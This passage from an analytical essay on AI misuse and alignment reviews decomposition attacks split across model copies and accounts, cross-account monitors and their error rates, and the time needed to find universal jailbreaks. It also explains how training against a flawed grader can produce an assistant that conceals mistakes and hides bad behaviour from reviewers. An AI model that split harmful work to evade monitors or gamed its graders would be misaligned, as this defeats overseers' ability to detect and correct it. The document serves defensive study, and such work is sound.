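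*Magnet* (2026) also found that checking sessions separately misses capability that an attacker builds up across them. It recommends that defenders focus less on what a user seems to intend and more on what the system has already produced for them. This makes sense for a decomposition attack, because the requests reveal little about intent.

### Monitoring across accounts

The 2025 benchmark assumed that the company could trace all of an attacker's requests to one user. Its researchers noted that switching accounts costs money and may itself leave traces. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) addressed attackers who switch accounts.

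Researchers built an attack in which an open model, gpt-oss-120b, planned the work and described each piece as ordinary engineering to separate copies of GPT-5.2, none of which was given the whole task. The open model solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises by itself, but with the GPT-5.2 copies it solved 37 to 40 per cent. A standard monitor caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks.

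Their own monitor groups similar requests from all accounts as they arrive. When a group contains enough mildly suspicious requests, a language model reads the worst of them together. In a test with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, this monitor caught 65.8 per cent of campaigns and wrongly refused something in 1.47 per cent of the harmless conversations. At the same rate of wrong refusals, the standard monitor caught 55 per cent.

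That is an improvement, but a service with a million conversations a day would still wrongly refuse something in nearly 15,000 of them. Greenblatt's monitors were allowed to flag only one harmless request in 1,000, and a flag only sent the request to a human reader. The advantage of grouping also shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and real traffic may well contain far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

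Six testers attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. Unexpectedly, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same wording across accounts. This partly answers the worry about a method that works every time, since a monitor that compares accounts can detect reuse that would get past a monitor that looks at each request alone.

A careful attacker can avoid leaving that trail. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) showed why no monitor can fully solve the problem from the company's records alone. Suppose three new accounts each ask for a different harmless piece of code. They might belong to three unrelated engineers, or to one attacker who will put the pieces together on his own computer. The records are identical either way, so any rule based on them must treat the engineers and the attacker alike.

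How much this matters in practice depends on how many honest people ask for the same things and whether they use accounts the company recognises. The company can treat new accounts with suspicion only if few honest requests come from them. Sun and colleagues tested ten policies, including no defence at all, on 91 tasks and on 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work. A policy could refuse at most 1 per cent of those requests and 0.5 per cent of unrelated traffic. None of the ten stopped the attacks within these limits. On types of task that were new to the defences, the policies that kept to the limits let at least 99 per cent of attacks through at the first attempt and all of them by the second.

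Misunderstanding the requests was not the main cause of the failure. One policy had an exact list of which request supplied which piece. With a single tally for all accounts, it stopped every attack but refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests for the same pieces, and with a separate tally for each account, it refused no requests and stopped no attacks. Across many settings, the policies typically refused an attacker's request about 1.03 times as often as a harmless request for the same thing, which is very close to the result for monitors that choose at random, shown in the last column of the earlier table.

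The attackers also learned from refusals. In a simulation, an automated attacker that could see only whether each request had got through succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time, compared with 47.2 per cent for one that never changed its approach. Greenblatt's plan gives attackers less of this feedback, because a flag leads to a review the user isn't told about, and then a ban. But the attacker may have the answer before anyone finishes the review, so he suggests suspending users who have collected many flags.

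The tasks and traffic were artificial, so these results establish a limit but don't show how often real attackers reach it. The researchers propose remedies including more reliable ways to link identities, higher costs for new identities, and controls on what people can do with the answers. The first two are close to what Greenblatt wanted from the passport check, so his plan looks sounder for a small, expensive biology service than for a general one that anyone can join.

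Robustness matters less for split attacks, since no single answer is a failure. But bans can't replace robustness unless the company knows which accounts belong to the same attacker.

### How long it takes to defeat a safeguard

Robustness matters more when the attacker has to ask for something openly harmful, and here developers have made progress since O'Gara and Greenblatt wrote. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time went from minutes to several hours.

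In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, one of the testers attributes the gains to targeted investment by companies rather than to the models' growing ability. Companies trained the models specifically for robustness and added safety classifiers. These classifiers are automated monitors, so the progress supports O'Gara's view that monitors need to be robust too. Robustness and monitoring also don't really compete for the same money, because a company that improves its classifiers is spending on both.

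Several hours is a large increase from a few minutes, but it is still less than a working day for one expert. It might stop a novice but would hardly delay an intelligence service. A universal jailbreak also breaks the assumption of independence, since the attacker can use it for all 100 requests. However, an attacker who lost an account and a verified identity with each failed attempt would take much longer than a tester to find a jailbreak that worked, so strict bans increase the protection that robustness provides.

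The figures are a year old and cover the categories that companies have tried hardest to protect. The tester said that a jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests took about five hours for one model, but that robustness varies widely between subjects, companies and types of access.

### Models that train and check other models

Robustness also matters for a reason unrelated to attackers. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that most proposals for aligning an AI system rely on helper models to train or check it. The system may exploit any weaknesses in those helpers.

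Training can exploit a model's errors without anyone planning it. Suppose a developer trains the bank's next assistant on scores from a grader model, and the grader scores replies that conceal a mistake slightly too high. Training will then tend to produce an assistant that conceals mistakes. The training process searches for the grader's errors as a human attacker would in other cases, and it tries far more inputs than any human could.

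The risk varies with the method. FAR.AI used its own judgement to rate five methods by how much ability and incentive the main system would have to exploit its helper.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on scores from a model that has learned people's preferences | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work that is too hard for them alone | Medium | High | High |
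| Imitating examples of human behaviour | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Repeatedly training a model to imitate what several copies of its predecessor can do together | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that only inspect the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive is strongest when training directly tries to increase the helper's score. A system has little opportunity to learn to evade a tool that inspects it only once, after training. But if developers keep adjusting the training until the inspection finds nothing, they may end up with a system that passes but still has the fault.

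A critic can reply that people keep correcting the grader during training. When the assistant starts to exploit a weakness, the reviewers see the odd replies, mark them down and retrain the grader. The grader therefore only has to be robust on the sort of replies the assistant currently gives, not on every possible input. Developers can also penalise the assistant for drifting too far from its starting point. On this account, a fragile grader wastes human effort but doesn't create a dangerous model.

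This seems a fair description of training where people can easily judge the replies. It is less convincing when the assistant exploits a weakness faster than people can correct it, or when its work is too hard for them to assess. Bad behaviour that fools both the reviewers and the grader would then earn a reward, and later corrections might teach the assistant to hide it better. How serious this is depends on how much human feedback future systems will need, which we don't know.

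The argument holds whichever label we choose for the bank theft, and would hold even if nobody had ever misused a model. But it supports making graders and monitors more robust, and a developer could do that while leaving the chat assistant as easy to fool as before. Some methods may carry over from one to the other. Greenblatt thinks the monitoring he proposes has a lot in common with AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are trying to.

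The argument also doesn't show that robustness research is the best response. FAR.AI's 2023 essay gave only a 20 per cent chance that the problem would be solved before AI transforms society, a 45 per cent chance that it would be solved afterwards and a 35 per cent chance that it never would be. "Solved" meant only that attackers couldn't in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Many researchers had already worked on robustness with modest results, so FAR.AI was more excited about alignment methods that still work when the helpers have weaknesses. Someone can therefore accept that fragile models are an alignment problem and still prefer to fund other work.

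### What each label would fund, measure and assign

People who think about misuse do include robustness among the responses to it. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, divide the possible responses into three stages. The first limits who can access a dangerous capability, the second limits the damage once somebody misuses it, and the third punishes offenders and helps victims. At the bank, the first could be an assistant that can't change phone numbers, the second a delay on transfers after such a change, and the third a prosecution and a refund.

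Anderljung and Hazell prefer to intervene at the later stages where that works, because early restrictions also hinder honest users. They think early restrictions are justified when the harm is severe, when measures at the other stages aren't enough, or when a company can target the restrictions narrowly. Their example of an early measure is an image generator with safeguards that block sexual images, plus steps to stop users from removing them. This is robustness work, although their essay is entirely about misuse, and Shah and colleagues also include robustness in their approach to misuse.

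The labels still lead to different priorities. The table shows what a developer would probably emphasise if it used only one of them.

| | Misuse | Alignment failure |
|---|---|---|
| Funds | Identity checks, monitoring across accounts, human reviewers, limits on access | Training against adversarial inputs, research on what goes on inside the model, graders that are harder to exploit |
| Measures | Campaigns stopped before the harm, honest users refused, the cost of a new identity | Failures per attempt and after many attempts, the effort needed to cause one |
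| Assigns the work to | The team that handles abuse, then the police and courts | The team that trains the model |

A developer that counted only the model's failures would find none in a decomposition attack, where each answer is acceptable on its own. If it instead counted only the campaigns it stopped, it could rate a fragile model and a robust one equally, and discover the difference only when an attacker used new accounts.

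*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) counts a flag only if it falls within a certain time window, so a monitor gets no credit for stopping a campaign after the harm is done or for flagging everyone at the outset. This rule suits a developer that wants to stop a person, but it would be an odd way to test a model's dispositions, because a model that is ready to falsify audit records has that fault before anyone asks it to.

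The label's largest practical effect may be on who does the work. Banning an attacker deals with only one person, because every copy of the model still has the weakness he used. Training can remove that weakness from every copy, but the attacker is still free to look for another. A company that files an incident under one heading and sends it to one team will probably take only one of these steps. Shah and colleagues' advice on mixed cases would send the bank theft to both teams, and the bank would have work to do too.

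The evidence from AISI doesn't suggest that developers neglect robustness once they call a harm misuse. The 40-fold increase in the effort needed to find a jailbreak was for biological misuse. Companies seem to have invested there because the possible harm is so great, regardless of how they label it. Protection varies widely between subjects, and developers may well have done little to stop a fraudster from learning how a bank approves its payments.
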